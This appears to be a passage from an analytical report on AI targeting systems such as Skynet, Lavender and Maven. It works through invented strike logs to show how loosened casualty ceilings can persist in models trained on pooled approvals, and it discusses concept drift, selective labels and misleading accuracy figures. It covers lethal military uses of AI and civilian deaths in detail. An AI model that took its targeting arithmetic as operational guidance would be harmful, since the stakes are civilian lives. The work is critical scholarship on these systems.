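The clearest reports of status labels concern systems that estimate whether a person belongs to an armed group. Leaked documents describe Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for terrorist organisations. It learned from a small number of known couriers. It gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work took him to the same regions as the couriers to meet contacts. As Nadibaidze and her colleagues recount, some critics saw a failure, while others, including the agency, saw an algorithm working as designed. Both readings are reasonable, because the software did find a man who travelled and phoned like a courier, but it was a mistake to treat that resemblance as evidence of membership.

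Israel's Lavender works similarly, according to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that interviewed intelligence personnel. Lavender scores Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from characteristics of known operatives, which, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), include patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. The Israeli military describes Lavender as merely a tool that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

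If those reports are accurate, policy could have influenced Lavender through the list of known operatives. Whoever compiled the list had to decide whether to include a police officer or clerk employed by Hamas, and a model trained on data about such people would flag others like them. But the list is not a record of strike approvals, since a man could be on it for years without anyone asking for permission to kill him.

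A model can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the rules of engagement. Before the war, a man who kept moving house might have been in hiding, but moving meant very little once the war had driven most of Gaza's people from their homes. It isn't publicly known whether anyone adjusted Lavender for this.

### Where a rule can sit

Most of the documented training data concerns objects and status, so a loosened rule may influence a targeting system without being in its training data. The rule could be in any of three places.

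A rule of engagement can enter a targeting model through its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The rule is then spread across many numbers that also affect other behavior, so developers can't remove it by deleting a line of code. They would have to retrain the model or correct its output.

A rule can also be a setting, which someone can change without retraining anything. Examples include the score cut-off and the blue boxes that mark no-strike zones on Maven's map. Palantir says that MetaConstellation, a product Ukraine uses to combine satellite and sensor data, can alert users when it detects conditions they have defined. Wood and his colleagues cite this as a way for operators to tailor the system to their needs. The large language models in Maven are a less clear case. Their developers train them on broad collections of text and code, but users can upload documents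 for them to analyse. An officer who uploaded last year's strike files as examples would be giving the model old decisions without changing its weights. Deleting the files would remove those examples, but someone would have to remember that they were there.

Finally, the rules can shape the habits of the people who use the tool. In the invented case, suppose the high command lowers the ceiling from fifteen expected deaths back to five. If the ceiling is a setting, a clerk changes a number and the building with ten expected deaths drops off the list that afternoon. Changing a habit takes longer. An officer who has spent months approving such cases may barely glance at the next one, especially if the software has put it near the top of the list.

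Reports on Lavender describe changes in habits and orders that would have required no retraining. For the first two weeks of the war, intelligence personnel checked samples of its output by hand. When a sample reached 90 percent accuracy, they reportedly stopped checking and treated the list as if it were an order. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would wrongly include about 100 people. One source said that staff then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The order of 7 October had also raised the casualty ceiling. With the same weights, the model could therefore have contributed to far more deaths in October than in September.

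This is the strongest support for the view of Nadibaidze and colleagues, who attribute the destruction in Gaza to how people and machines worked together within a particular doctrine and set of rules, rather than to the tools' outputs or technical characteristics. AI helped the military produce targets faster, but commanders decided what counted as a target and how many bystander deaths to allow per target. They add that the designers' choices also reflect the doctrine of the military that employs them.

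Nadibaidze and her co-authors are right about the main causes, as far as the public record goes, but their denial is too sweeping. Two models with the same cut-off and the same hurried officers will still pick out different people if they were trained on different lists. They seem to accept this elsewhere, when they warn that data from past conflicts will often be "historical, different, insufficient, or simply wrong". Their argument is most useful as a caution about evidence. A rise in civilian deaths after an army adopts AI does not show that the model learned a looser rule, because the orders, the settings or the users may have changed instead.

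### Has targeting AI inherited the assumptions of earlier wars?

Some commentators say that past strike decisions have shaped targeting models. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* says that American signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen sometimes targeted military-aged men because of the town they lived in. It cites a 2015 finding by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that such strikes involved confusing civilian with combatant conduct in certain cultures. The article then claims that this confusion "has been encoded into targeting AI", but names no system, dataset or test. The Stimson finding may well be sound, but it is about strikes and came two years before Project Maven began, so it cannot show what any later model learned.

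The same article makes the more careful claim that AI trained on those campaigns could repeat their excesses. This follows from how supervised learning works. If analysts labelled men as militants because of their age and address, a model trained on those labels would tend to do the same. But there is no evidence that anyone has trained a fielded system on them.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* suggests that algorithms may have matched two civilian cars to a pattern learned from car bombings in earlier wars, and warns of "buried weights from old data". In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after he had loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in southern Lebanon, who had also been seen with water jugs.

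The article also concedes that no one can know how those targets were selected, so the link to AI is a conjecture. There are other reasons for doubt. Different militaries carried out the two strikes, and the article connects them only through Israel's later partnership with Palantir. It describes the Maven Smart System as a response to car bombs, whereas CSIS traces the system to a shortage of analysts, incompatible data sources and the slow handover from finding a target to striking it. And the Pentagon's inspector general blamed the Kabul strike on confirmation bias, which can lead people who expect a bomb to mistake water for explosives even when no software is involved.

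Even a proven match would show something narrower than an inherited rule of engagement. The idea that men loading heavy containers may be preparing a car bomb is a belief about the enemy, which becomes outdated when the enemy changes methods, whereas a casualty ceiling becomes outdated when a government revises it. To tell which of the two a model had learned, an investigator would need its training labels, the dates people assigned them and the orders in force at the time. No military has published all three for a targeting model.

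## What does a model learn from approvals made under different rules?

Without those records, nobody outside a military can check whether changing rules affected a fielded model. But the mathematics of training is well understood, so we can still calculate what a model would learn from approvals made in several policy periods. If the data doesn't include the rule, the model learns an average of the answers officers gave under all the rules, weighted by how many similar cases each period supplied. In practice, the model may learn a blend of the rules, the busiest period's rule, or a separate rule for each period.

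### An invented log

Suppose a command's log covers three periods. The ceiling is three expected civilian deaths in periods A and C and fifteen in period B, when the fighting is heaviest. In every period, 5 percent of nominations have a forecast of ten deaths. For simplicity, officers approve every nomination up to the ceiling, refuse the rest and never ask a general for an exception. The log doesn't record the ceiling, and nothing else in the files shows which period a case came from.

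| Period | Ceiling | Nominations | Forecasts of ten deaths | Recorded answers to those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 refusals |
| B | 15 | 12,000 | 600 | 600 approvals |
| C | 3 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 refusals |

For the forecast of ten, the training data therefore contain 800 cases that look alike, 600 with the label 1 and 200 with the label 0. The model must give them all the same score, *p*. One common way to train a model is to penalise each score by its squared distance from the label. The total penalty for these cases is

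600 × (1 − *p*)² + 200 × *p*²

A score of 1 gives a penalty of 200, and a score of 0 gives 600. The lowest possible penalty is 150, at a score of 0.75. After training, the model scores every ten-death case at 0.75.

With a cut-off of 50 percent, the software puts all of these cases forward. It does the same for any other forecast from four to fifteen, if the three periods supplied such cases in the same proportions. Forecasts up to three score 100 percent and forecasts above fifteen score zero, so the model's effective ceiling, the highest forecast at which it still puts a case forward, is fifteen. That is higher than the ceiling of three set in two of the three periods, including the latest.

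Training on pooled approvals averages the answers to each kind of case, not the ceilings. The average ceiling, weighted by nominations, is twelve, but the model's scores don't change at twelve, because in every period an eleven-death case got the same answer as a thirteen-death case. The model's effective ceiling depends only on whether the cut-off score is above or below 0.75. An engineer who raised the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 to shorten the list would lower the effective ceiling from fifteen to three, perhaps without knowing that the model had one.

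A cruder model that can only fit a smooth slope from "approve" to "refuse" can't reproduce the sharp drops after three and fifteen, so its effective ceiling might be a number that no order contained.

### The mixture formula

The same reasoning works for any log. Let *η* be the true proportion of approvals among cases with features *x*. The average squared penalty for a score of *p* is

*η*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *η*)*p*² = *η*(1 − *η*) + (*p* − *η*)²

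The first term on the right doesn't depend on the score, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *η*. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives this proof and a matching one for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for training classifiers, based on the logarithm of the score. Under either penalty, the best possible score is the true chance of approval given the features, P(*y* = 1 | *x*).

If the cases came from periods with different rules, the ordinary laws of probability split that chance into parts:

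P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *r*), summed over every rule *r*

The first factor is the weight of a rule, meaning the proportion of cases like *x* that officers decided under it. The second is the chance of approval under that rule. For the ten-death cases, the weights are 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and the chances of approval are 0, 1 and 0, which gives 75 percent again. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the corresponding result for numerical ratings, which is that a model fitted to them by least squares learns their average over whatever conditions the data don't record.

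A period's weight depends on how many cases officers decided in it, so a month with 12,000 decisions counts for more than a year with 2,000. Armies often fight hardest when their rules are loosest, as Israel did in the autumn of 2023, so the loosest rules can get the most weight. The weights can also differ by type of target. The same model could apply period B's rule to houses and period C's rule to bridges, although no order ever set different rules for the two.

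Real officers don't approve everything the ceiling allows. If those in period B had approved only 80 percent of the ten-death cases, the pooled score would be 60 percent and the effective ceiling would still be fifteen. The score would drop below the 50 percent cut-off only if they had refused more than a third of the strikes the looser rule permitted. So individual officers in period B could have shown considerable restraint without changing the list of targets the software proposes.

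The formula describes an ideal model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern. A real model has to estimate from similar cases, and its designers influence which cases count as similar when they choose the features and the algorithm. These limits add errors to the model's estimate of the average, but they don't give it the missing rule.

No one can recover the rules from the score, either. A score of 75 percent could come from two rules that every officer obeyed, or from one rule about which a quarter of the officers disagreed with the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect such conflicts by training models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They used two sets of human judgements made by different criteria. Features of the answers explained 89 and 77 percent of the variation in the predicted scores when the researchers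 used each set alone, but only 53 percent when they combined the sets. A drop like that is a sign that something missing from the data affected the labels, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

### Hidden context and concept drift

In the invented log, the casualty ceiling is a hidden context, a condition that affected the labels but is missing from the model's data. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) gives everyday examples. Mild weather means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, and Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas about haircuts. A more technical example is a program that moved work between computers based only on the length of each machine's queues, although whether a machine was overloaded also depended on the kind of work it was doing.

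Concept drift occurs when a change in the hidden context changes the correct answer for a case whose features have stayed the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more broadly and separates two sources. The first is a change in P(*x*), the mix of cases, as when fighting moves from villages into a city and the forecasts of civilian deaths rise. The second is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the answers to those cases, as when a government raises the ceiling. Researchers sometimes call the first kind "virtual" drift because it doesn't move the boundary between yes and no.

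Virtual drift can still do harm in a pooled log. If the move into the city happened in period B, most of the log's urban cases would carry period B's labels, and P(*r* | *x*) would shift towards the looser rule for every urban target. This effect requires the rule and the mix of cases to change together, as they often do in war.

Period C has the same ceiling as period A, so it is what researchers call a recurring context. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (Halstead, Koh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a forecast of air quality between two pollution sensors. The correct forecast depends on the wind, which the data don't include. When an east wind returns, measurements from the last east wind become useful again, even if they are older than those from the west wind in between. Similarly, period A's refusals are a better guide to period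 C's rule than period B's newer approvals. Real policy has also recurred, as when Donald Trump restored his first-term rules for strikes outside the main war zones.

A rule can also change gradually. Widmer and Kubat model this as a period in which a growing share of the labels follow the new rule instead of the old one, as with something like a measuring device that at first fails only occasionally. An order that reaches some units on Monday and others on Friday would have a similar effect. Suppose the ceiling falls from fifteen expected deaths to three, and on Wednesday 40 percent of decisions still follow the old order. A case with ten expected deaths then has a 40 percent chance of approval that day, so the labels for such cases are mixed even if the model is given the date.

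Recording the ceiling would remove much of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, treat the context as everything that determines the current state of the data, and note that a label for the current task gives only some information about that context. A column that reads "15" would not show whether a junior officer could use that ceiling without higher approval, or whether a daily limit on strikes had nearly been reached.

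The features can change their meaning too. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) give the example of a salary that counts as a high income one year but may not in a later year, because other people's pay has risen. A new forecasting method, like the one Israel adopted in 2023, can similarly change what the same forecast of civilian deaths means, although that forecast is supposed to be a count of people and so should have a more stable meaning than "high income".

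### When the rules blend and when one wins

If the software shows users its scores or ranks targets by them, the 75 percent figure directly affects what they see. The ten-death cases will be in the middle of the list, below those with forecasts of up to three deaths and above those with forecasts over fifteen. An officer may never reach them on a day with many low-risk targets, but on a quiet day they may be at the top of the list. The number of civilian deaths an officer is asked to accept would then depend on which other targets were listed that day, although none of the three rules was meant to work that way.

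Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed criteria on models that score chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons they used, human raters had picked the more helpful of two answers, and in the other half they had picked the less harmful one. The researchers trained one model on each half and a third on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. The model trained for helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained for harmlessness and 25.1 percent for the combined model.

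This is good evidence that pooling labels made under two criteria can produce behaviour that neither criterion would have produced. It is weaker evidence for the mixture formula. These models learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, and the researchers prove that such training combines criteria by a rule other than simple averaging. The 25.1 percent is also a proportion of prompts, and on any single prompt the combined model preferred one answer or the other, so it may have followed one criterion for some prompts and the other for the rest.

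A cut-off turns the blended estimate into a decision that matches one side. In the invented log, any cut-off below 75 percent leads to approval across the whole range from four to fifteen deaths, as in period B, and any cut-off above it leads to refusal, as in periods A and C. At the common choice of 50 percent, the decision follows the rule behind the majority of similar cases. It would be the same if periods A and C had supplied a combined 599 refusals instead of 200, because period B's 600 approvals would still be a majority.

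Some training methods fix this choice before anyone sets a cut-off. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares what a model needs to learn under different penalties. If the penalty counts only right and wrong answers, the best model learns only the most common answer, not how common it was. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) notes the same limitation in the hinge loss, a penalty widely used in support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. The ideal model under that penalty retains only whether the chance of approval is above one half. A model trained this way on the invented log would put forward ten-death cases without any sign that officers had refused a quarter of them, and nobody could restore the stricter rule by raising the cut-off.

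### When the file gives away the date

So far the log has contained no clue about when an officer decided a case. Real files would probably contain many, such as a new drone camera, a shift in the fighting to another city, or a redesigned report form. If a model can use such clues to tell the periods apart, it can learn a separate rule for each without being given the rules.

*Extracting Hidden Context*, by Harries, Sammut and Horn, shows how this happens in a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of tests on their features. Their example tree predicts whether a stock market will rise. It first splits the cases by year, then uses one indicator for the early years and a different one for the later years. Nobody had marked the change in the market in the training data. The tree splits by year because doing so makes the remaining labels easier to predict.

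They also tested the idea on artificial data in which three rules applied in turn, each for two periods. A standard decision tree that received the time of each example split these six periods into twelve intervals, some of them spurious. A program called Splice then grouped the intervals that seemed to follow the same rule, and recovered all three rules plus one that was wrong. These examples had three simple features and no errors in the labels, so a strike log would be a much harder test. But the result shows that the time of each example can be enough to separate rules that aren't recorded in the data.

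Whether learning separate rules is the best outcome depends on which period's rule the model applies to a new case, and the clues it uses to identify the period can mislead it. Suppose that all the ten-death cases in period A came from an old camera and all those in periods B and C came from a new one. The log contains only refusals for the old camera, which gives a score of zero, and 600 approvals and 100 refusals for the new camera, which gives a score of 86 percent. Every new case comes from the new camera. Including the camera as a feature therefore removes period A's refusals from the average, which raises the score and moves it further from what the current ceiling requires.

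A strike's location can have a more disturbing effect. Suppose the heavy fighting in period B was mostly in the north, and the ten-death cases divide as follows.

| Place | Approvals (period B) | Refusals (periods A and C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 20 | 96% |
| South | 100 | 180 | 36% |

With a cut-off of 50 percent, the software now puts forward a northern building with a forecast of ten deaths and holds back a southern one with the same forecast, although the current limit is three deaths in both places. Families in the north would be at greater risk because their neighbourhood had been fought over while the rules were loose. A developer examining the model might even conclude that it had learned something about the north, such as that targets there have greater military value.

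Sometimes the clue points to the right period. If headquarters introduced a new report form at the start of period C, every ten-death case on that form was refused, and the model scores new ten-death cases on it at zero. This is correct for as long as period C's rule stays in force. If the government raises the ceiling again without changing the form, the model will keep scoring these cases at zero. If it changes the form as well, the score will depend on how the particular algorithm handles a value that does not appear in the log.

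Giving the model the date doesn't solve this, because every new case has a later date than any in the log. In the tree that Harries and his colleagues describe, a future case always falls into the most recent branch. For the invented log, the tree would therefore apply period C's rule, which is right until the next revision. Other algorithms may extend a trend past the end of the data, which makes little sense for a ceiling that a minister can change overnight.

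Cai and Ye describe a dilemma. A model that ignores time can learn from all 800 ten-death cases but can't follow a change in the rule. A model that adapts to each period has only 100 such cases from period C, and it may learn chance patterns from those months that don't last. Cai and Ye try to get some of both advantages by adjusting the features according to the time of each case. Their method addresses features whose meaning shifts over time, which is a different problem from a ceiling that moves from fifteen to three while the meaning of ten deaths stays the same.

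Software can also work out explicitly which earlier period the present resembles. Halstead and his colleagues built a system that keeps a separate classifier for each set of conditions it has encountered. For every new case, it combines how well each classifier fits the most recent labelled cases with how often one set of conditions has followed another. In their tests, it matched the true conditions with precision and recall above 0.9, meaning that it rarely chose the wrong set or missed the right one.

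The system would have more difficulty detecting a revision in the invented log, because most cases carry no information about the ceiling. An officer approves a two-death case and refuses a twenty-death case under either rule. Only 5 percent of nominations have a forecast of ten deaths, so after a revision the system would need about 20 nominations, on average, to reach one whose answer could reveal the change. If the software made a recommendation on that case before an officer decided it, the recommendation would follow the old rule.

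It is also odd to guess the rule at all, because a military can look up its own casualty ceiling in the signed order that set it. The ceiling is hidden only because nobody recorded it in the file.

### What an accuracy figure measures

Developers normally test a model on cases held out from training. Suppose the developer holds out a random sample of the invented log, and the ten-death cases are the only ones between the two ceilings. The pooled model's output would differ from the label only for the ten-death cases in periods A and C, which are 200 of the 16,000 nominations, so its accuracy on the sample would be about 98.75 percent.

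If the model were tested only on period C's cases, it would still be right 95 percent of the time, but it would be wrong about every case on which the two ceilings differ. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) measures a change of rule by the probability that the old and new rules disagree about a randomly chosen case. By that measure, the cut from fifteen to three is a change of only 5 percent. The measure is sensible for bounding the total number of mistakes, but it doesn't take into account that in each of these mistakes the model would recommend a strike with ten expected deaths when the limit is three.

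Some recent experiments on military judgements report even higher accuracy. In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), Clara Maathuis trained software to judge whether an attack was proportionate. She described each attack by four features. Civilian injuries, civilian deaths and military advantage were each low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects was yes or no. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible cases.

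The labels came from an expert rule, so these experiments provide no direct evidence about commanders' approvals. Maathuis doesn't list the verdict for each case, but an earlier paper gives an example of such a rule. In *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), Maathuis and Scharringa class an attack as highly disproportionate if it would cause few injuries, many deaths and damage to civilian objects for a very low military advantage.

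Maathuis used Q-learning, a method in which software tries out answers and learns from rewards. At each step the software received one of the 54 cases and answered "proportional" or "disproportional". It gained ten points if it matched the expert rule and lost ten if it didn't. After 1,000 training rounds of several steps each, it matched the rule on all 54 cases, judging 20 attacks disproportionate and 34 proportionate.

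Maathuis concludes that Q-learning can reliably encode fixed rules about proportionality, and her results support that for a list this short. But the test used the same 54 cases as the training, so a perfect score shows that the software had memorised the expert's answers. If the expert had called all 54 attacks proportionate, including those with many deaths and little military advantage, the same training would have produced software that gave those answers, again with 100 percent accuracy. The score measures how closely the software follows the expert's rule. More training on the rule's answers can't show whether the rule is a sound reading of the law, which is a question for lawyers and commanders.

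In her companion paper, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* (2026), Maathuis trained two other reinforcement-learning algorithms on 54 cases built from the same features. PPO scored 100 percent and SARSA only about 44 percent. If the expert's verdicts were divided as before, always answering "proportional" would have scored 63 percent. Neither algorithm's score is evidence of how well the expert understood proportionality. Maathuis mentions possible overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to cope with new ones, and suggests adding variables and data.

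The most relevant result for changing rules is a smaller one, in which Maathuis repeated the Q-learning experiment with a wider definition of injury that included psychological harm. The 54 cases had the same levels of low, medium and high, but the expert rule now made 22 of them disproportionate instead of 20. The software agreed with every verdict under both definitions, although the definitions lead to different verdicts on at least two attacks.

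Those two attacks are like the ten-death cases in the invented log. If someone pooled equal numbers of labels from both versions and left out which definition the expert had used, each attack would have as many "proportional" labels as "disproportional" ones, and a model would score it at 50 percent. If only those two verdicts changed, a model trained on the narrower definition would still agree with the wider one on 52 of the 54 cases, or 96 percent, but it would be wrong about the two attacks that the new definition was meant to catch.

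## Can a loosened rule persist in a model after it is revised?

When a command lowers its casualty ceiling, officers must follow the new order as soon as it takes effect, but the order does not change a model that engineers trained the month before. A model trained on period B's approvals can therefore still reflect the rule behind them after period B ends. Nobody has published evidence that this has happened with strike approvals, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of models. Much of the arithmetic depends on how many forbidden cases the staff still propose, which a commander might never think to check.

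### How an old rule stays in use

The simplest way for a loosened rule to persist is for nobody to update the model. A model trained at the end of period B would have learned from 100 refusals of ten-death cases in period A and 600 approvals in period B. It would score such cases at 86 percent, and would still do so after the ceiling fell from fifteen deaths to three. Some models are what Lesort and colleagues call "frozen", meaning that developers deploy them with weights that no longer change. A military has good reason to freeze a model, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

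IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, argues that militaries must keep reassessing a model after they deploy it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, finds no indication that Israel had a process for correcting its model during operations. This is weak evidence that no such process existed, since Israel would probably keep it secret.

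Retraining may not remove the loosened rule if engineers keep the old labels. When they add period C's 100 refusals to the earlier records, the score falls only from 86 to 75 percent, so software with a 50 percent cut-off still gives period B's answer.

Engineers could delete period B's records and still pass its rule on to a new model. Suppose they need more training examples than people have time to label, so they have the old model label 1,000 new ten-death cases. The old model scores such cases at 86 percent, so with a cut-off of 50 percent it marks all 1,000 as approvals. A successor trained on these labels will score such cases at 100 percent, because the cut-off has left no refusals among them. An auditor who checked the dates would miss the old rule's influence, since every example would be newer than the revision.

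Old output can also survive wherever someone has stored it. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, Israel set up a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a bank of targets before the next war, because its air force used to run out of known targets after a few weeks. Scores can move between systems too. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reports that estimates from several Israeli algorithms fed into Gospel, a system that analysts could query for targets.

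An entry that only identifies a rocket launcher remains valid when the ceiling changes. But a stored "5 Low" from the American method depends on a ceiling, and so does a list of buildings that someone has cleared for attack. If period B's list included the house with ten expected deaths, the house would stay on it until someone reviewed the entry.

The strike on the school in Minab shows the harm an unexamined entry can cause. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. A recent photograph could have corrected the outdated information about the building, but no photograph would show that a ceiling in the rules of engagement had changed.

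### When staff stop proposing forbidden cases

So far, the staff in the invented log have nominated ten-death cases at the same rate in every period. But each nomination takes work, so after the ceiling falls to three, most real staff would soon stop nominating targets they expect an officer to refuse.

Suppose, then, that only five such cases reach an officer in each strict period, instead of 100. The log now contains 600 approvals and 10 refusals, and the pooled score is

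600 ÷ 610 ≈ 98%

The officers have followed the same rules as before. The score has risen from 75 to 98 percent because the staff followed them too.

The score would fall to 50 percent once the log held as many refusals as approvals, which would take 590 more refusals. At five refusals per period, that would take 118 more periods like C. If each lasted six months, the model would keep scoring ten-death cases above 50 percent for 59 years. With 100 refusals per period, it would take only four more periods.

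An engineer might try to solve this by giving old labels less weight. Suppose a label keeps a tenth of its weight after each period, so that one from period C counts as 1, one from period B as 0.1 and one from period A as 0.01. If refusals are plentiful, the weighted approvals total 60 and the weighted refusals 101. The score is then 60 ÷ 161, or 37 percent, which is below the cut-off, so the software follows the current rule. If refusals are scarce, their weighted total is only 5.05, and the score is 60 ÷ 65.05, or 92 percent.

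| Refusals in each strict period | Score with equal weights | Score with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 37% |
| 5 | 98% | 92% |

With scarce refusals, this discount would lower the score to 52 percent after one more period like C and to 10 percent after two. But to get the score below 50 percent by the end of period C, the engineer would have to cut each label's weight to less than 1/120 of its previous value every period. That would also discard nearly everything else in the older cases, including lessons that never depended on the ceiling.

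If the command sets a software filter to remove every case above three expected deaths before an officer sees it, officers never refuse those cases and the log gains no labels for them. The filter protects people while it is in place, but the model behind it hasn't changed. Period B's rule would return if someone switched off the filter or copied the model into a system without one.

Software that proposes targets could have the opposite effect. A model with period B's rule would keep proposing ten-death cases to officers, and every refusal would be a new label against the old rule. This correction works only if officers do refuse and someone records the refusals. According to *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Tal Mimran, a lecturer at Hebrew University who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government, says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets proposed by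 machines. But he also told NPR that analysts under pressure will be more likely to accept a machine's recommendations whether or not they are correct (Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*). If an officer approved a case out of habit, the approval would add to the majority of labels that follow the old rule.

### The selective labels problem

Researchers have studied a similar shortage of evidence in courts, hospitals and banks. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes data in which people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant on bail. A model that predicts missed court dates can therefore learn only from the people whom judges released.

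Medicine has an older name, "verification bias," for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper about tests whose accuracy researchers could check only on patients whom doctors had sent for a definitive examination. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites lending studies in which testing an algorithm on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of its accuracy for all applicants.

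Strike approvals only partly fit this pattern. The label is the officer's decision, so every case that reaches an officer has one. The cases missing from the data are those nobody nominated. In one respect this is worse than the bail problem, because a court has a file on each defendant it keeps in jail, while a target that no analyst proposed may have no file.

The problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluators collect their data under the same decision system they want to improve. If staff nominate only five ten-death cases in period C, the pooled model will be wrong about five of roughly 1,900 nominations. Its accuracy on current cases will rise from 95 to 99.7 percent, even though it has become more confident in the superseded rule.

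Statisticians often correct for a selective sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it has too few of. If engineers knew that staff had held back 95 of every 100 ten-death cases, they could count each refusal 20 times and recover the score of 75 percent. But if staff had held back all 100, the engineers would have no ten-death cases to reweight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew.

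De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest using decisions on which experts consistently agree. That could mislead a developer of a targeting model, because officers under the same casualty ceiling agree for a reason unrelated to their expertise. In period B, for example, all 600 decisions on ten-death cases were approvals. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues relies instead on differences between decision-makers. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would keep in jail, which shows how such defendants behave once released. But a casualty ceiling binds every officer, so in period C no lenient officer would approve the cases that others refuse.

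JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, reviewed the May 2021 fighting in Gaza and found that the Israeli military's system lacked data for training its algorithms on "what is not a target" (JINSA, 2021). Analysts had examined some intelligence and decided that it did not point to a target, but nobody had kept the records. JINSA praises the system at length, so it had no obvious motive to invent the flaw.

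These rejections were findings about the buildings themselves, not refusals under a ceiling. If an analyst decides that a building is an ordinary workshop, that finding stays correct when the ceiling changes. JINSA's report therefore can't show that an Israeli model kept a loosened rule, but it does show that a military with an advanced programme had kept its positive examples and lost its negative ones. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice president for policy, told NPR in 2023 that he hoped the Israelis had since fixed the problem. There is no public sign of whether they did.

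A model trained without negative examples can behave as if it had learned a loose rule, even if it has never seen a label from a loose period. Suppose engineers try to remove the superseded rule by discarding periods A and B and training only on period C, when staff nominated nothing above the ceiling of three. Every remaining label is an approval, so the simplest model that fits the log approves everything, including cases with ten or fifty expected deaths.

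### Can a few new labels outweigh a long history?

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest experiment to the invented log, a simulation of a program called PORTAL. PORTAL chooses among several fixed ways of classifying new cases instead of retraining a model, and it can request a few correct labels to determine which is performing best.

The simulation had four ways of classifying cases and three possible classes. At first, the most common class accounted for 72.5 percent of cases and the next for 22.5 percent. At the fiftieth batch, the researchers swapped those two figures. The cases looked the same, but the choice that had been best was now wrong for most of them, much as an approval becomes wrong when a ceiling falls. The table gives averages over five runs for the batches after the swap.

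| Treatment of old labels | Accuracy | New labels requested |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all at full weight | 22.5% | 0 |
| Keep all, but request one check per batch | 27.2% | 73 |
| Multiply their weight by 0.9 with each batch | 67.7% | 150 |
| Discard all after each batch | 64.1% | 150 |

If the labels had never reversed, the full history would have given 72.2 percent accuracy. After the reversal, the full history was the worst option, and PORTAL requested no new labels. The program stops requesting labels when those left in its budget could not change its choice, and after 50 batches of old evidence, they could not. In the invented log, the new labels are missing because staff stop nominating, but in both cases the old evidence prevents the collection of labels that would correct it.

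The regular checks gave the more surprising result. PORTAL received about 73 labels, many of which contradicted its choice, yet accuracy improved by less than five points. One reason is a quirk in the program, which kept sending its first check to the same half of the cases. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish more generally between obtaining a label that reveals a change and replacing enough old evidence to act on it. Period C's five refusals also reveal a change, but there are 600 approvals against them.

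Discounting did well here, and the program settled on the right choice within seven batches on average. However, it received a steady supply of about three new labels per batch. In stable conditions, it used about 150 labels to reach the accuracy that the full history reached with none.

### What a network keeps after an update

PORTAL keeps its old evidence as counts that anyone can inspect or reduce, whereas a neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights. Because training from scratch takes more computing, engineers often update a network by training it further from its existing weights, which is called a warm start. Whether period B's rule would survive such an update depends on how easily new training overwrites old learning, and experiments have found both rapid forgetting and lasting traces.

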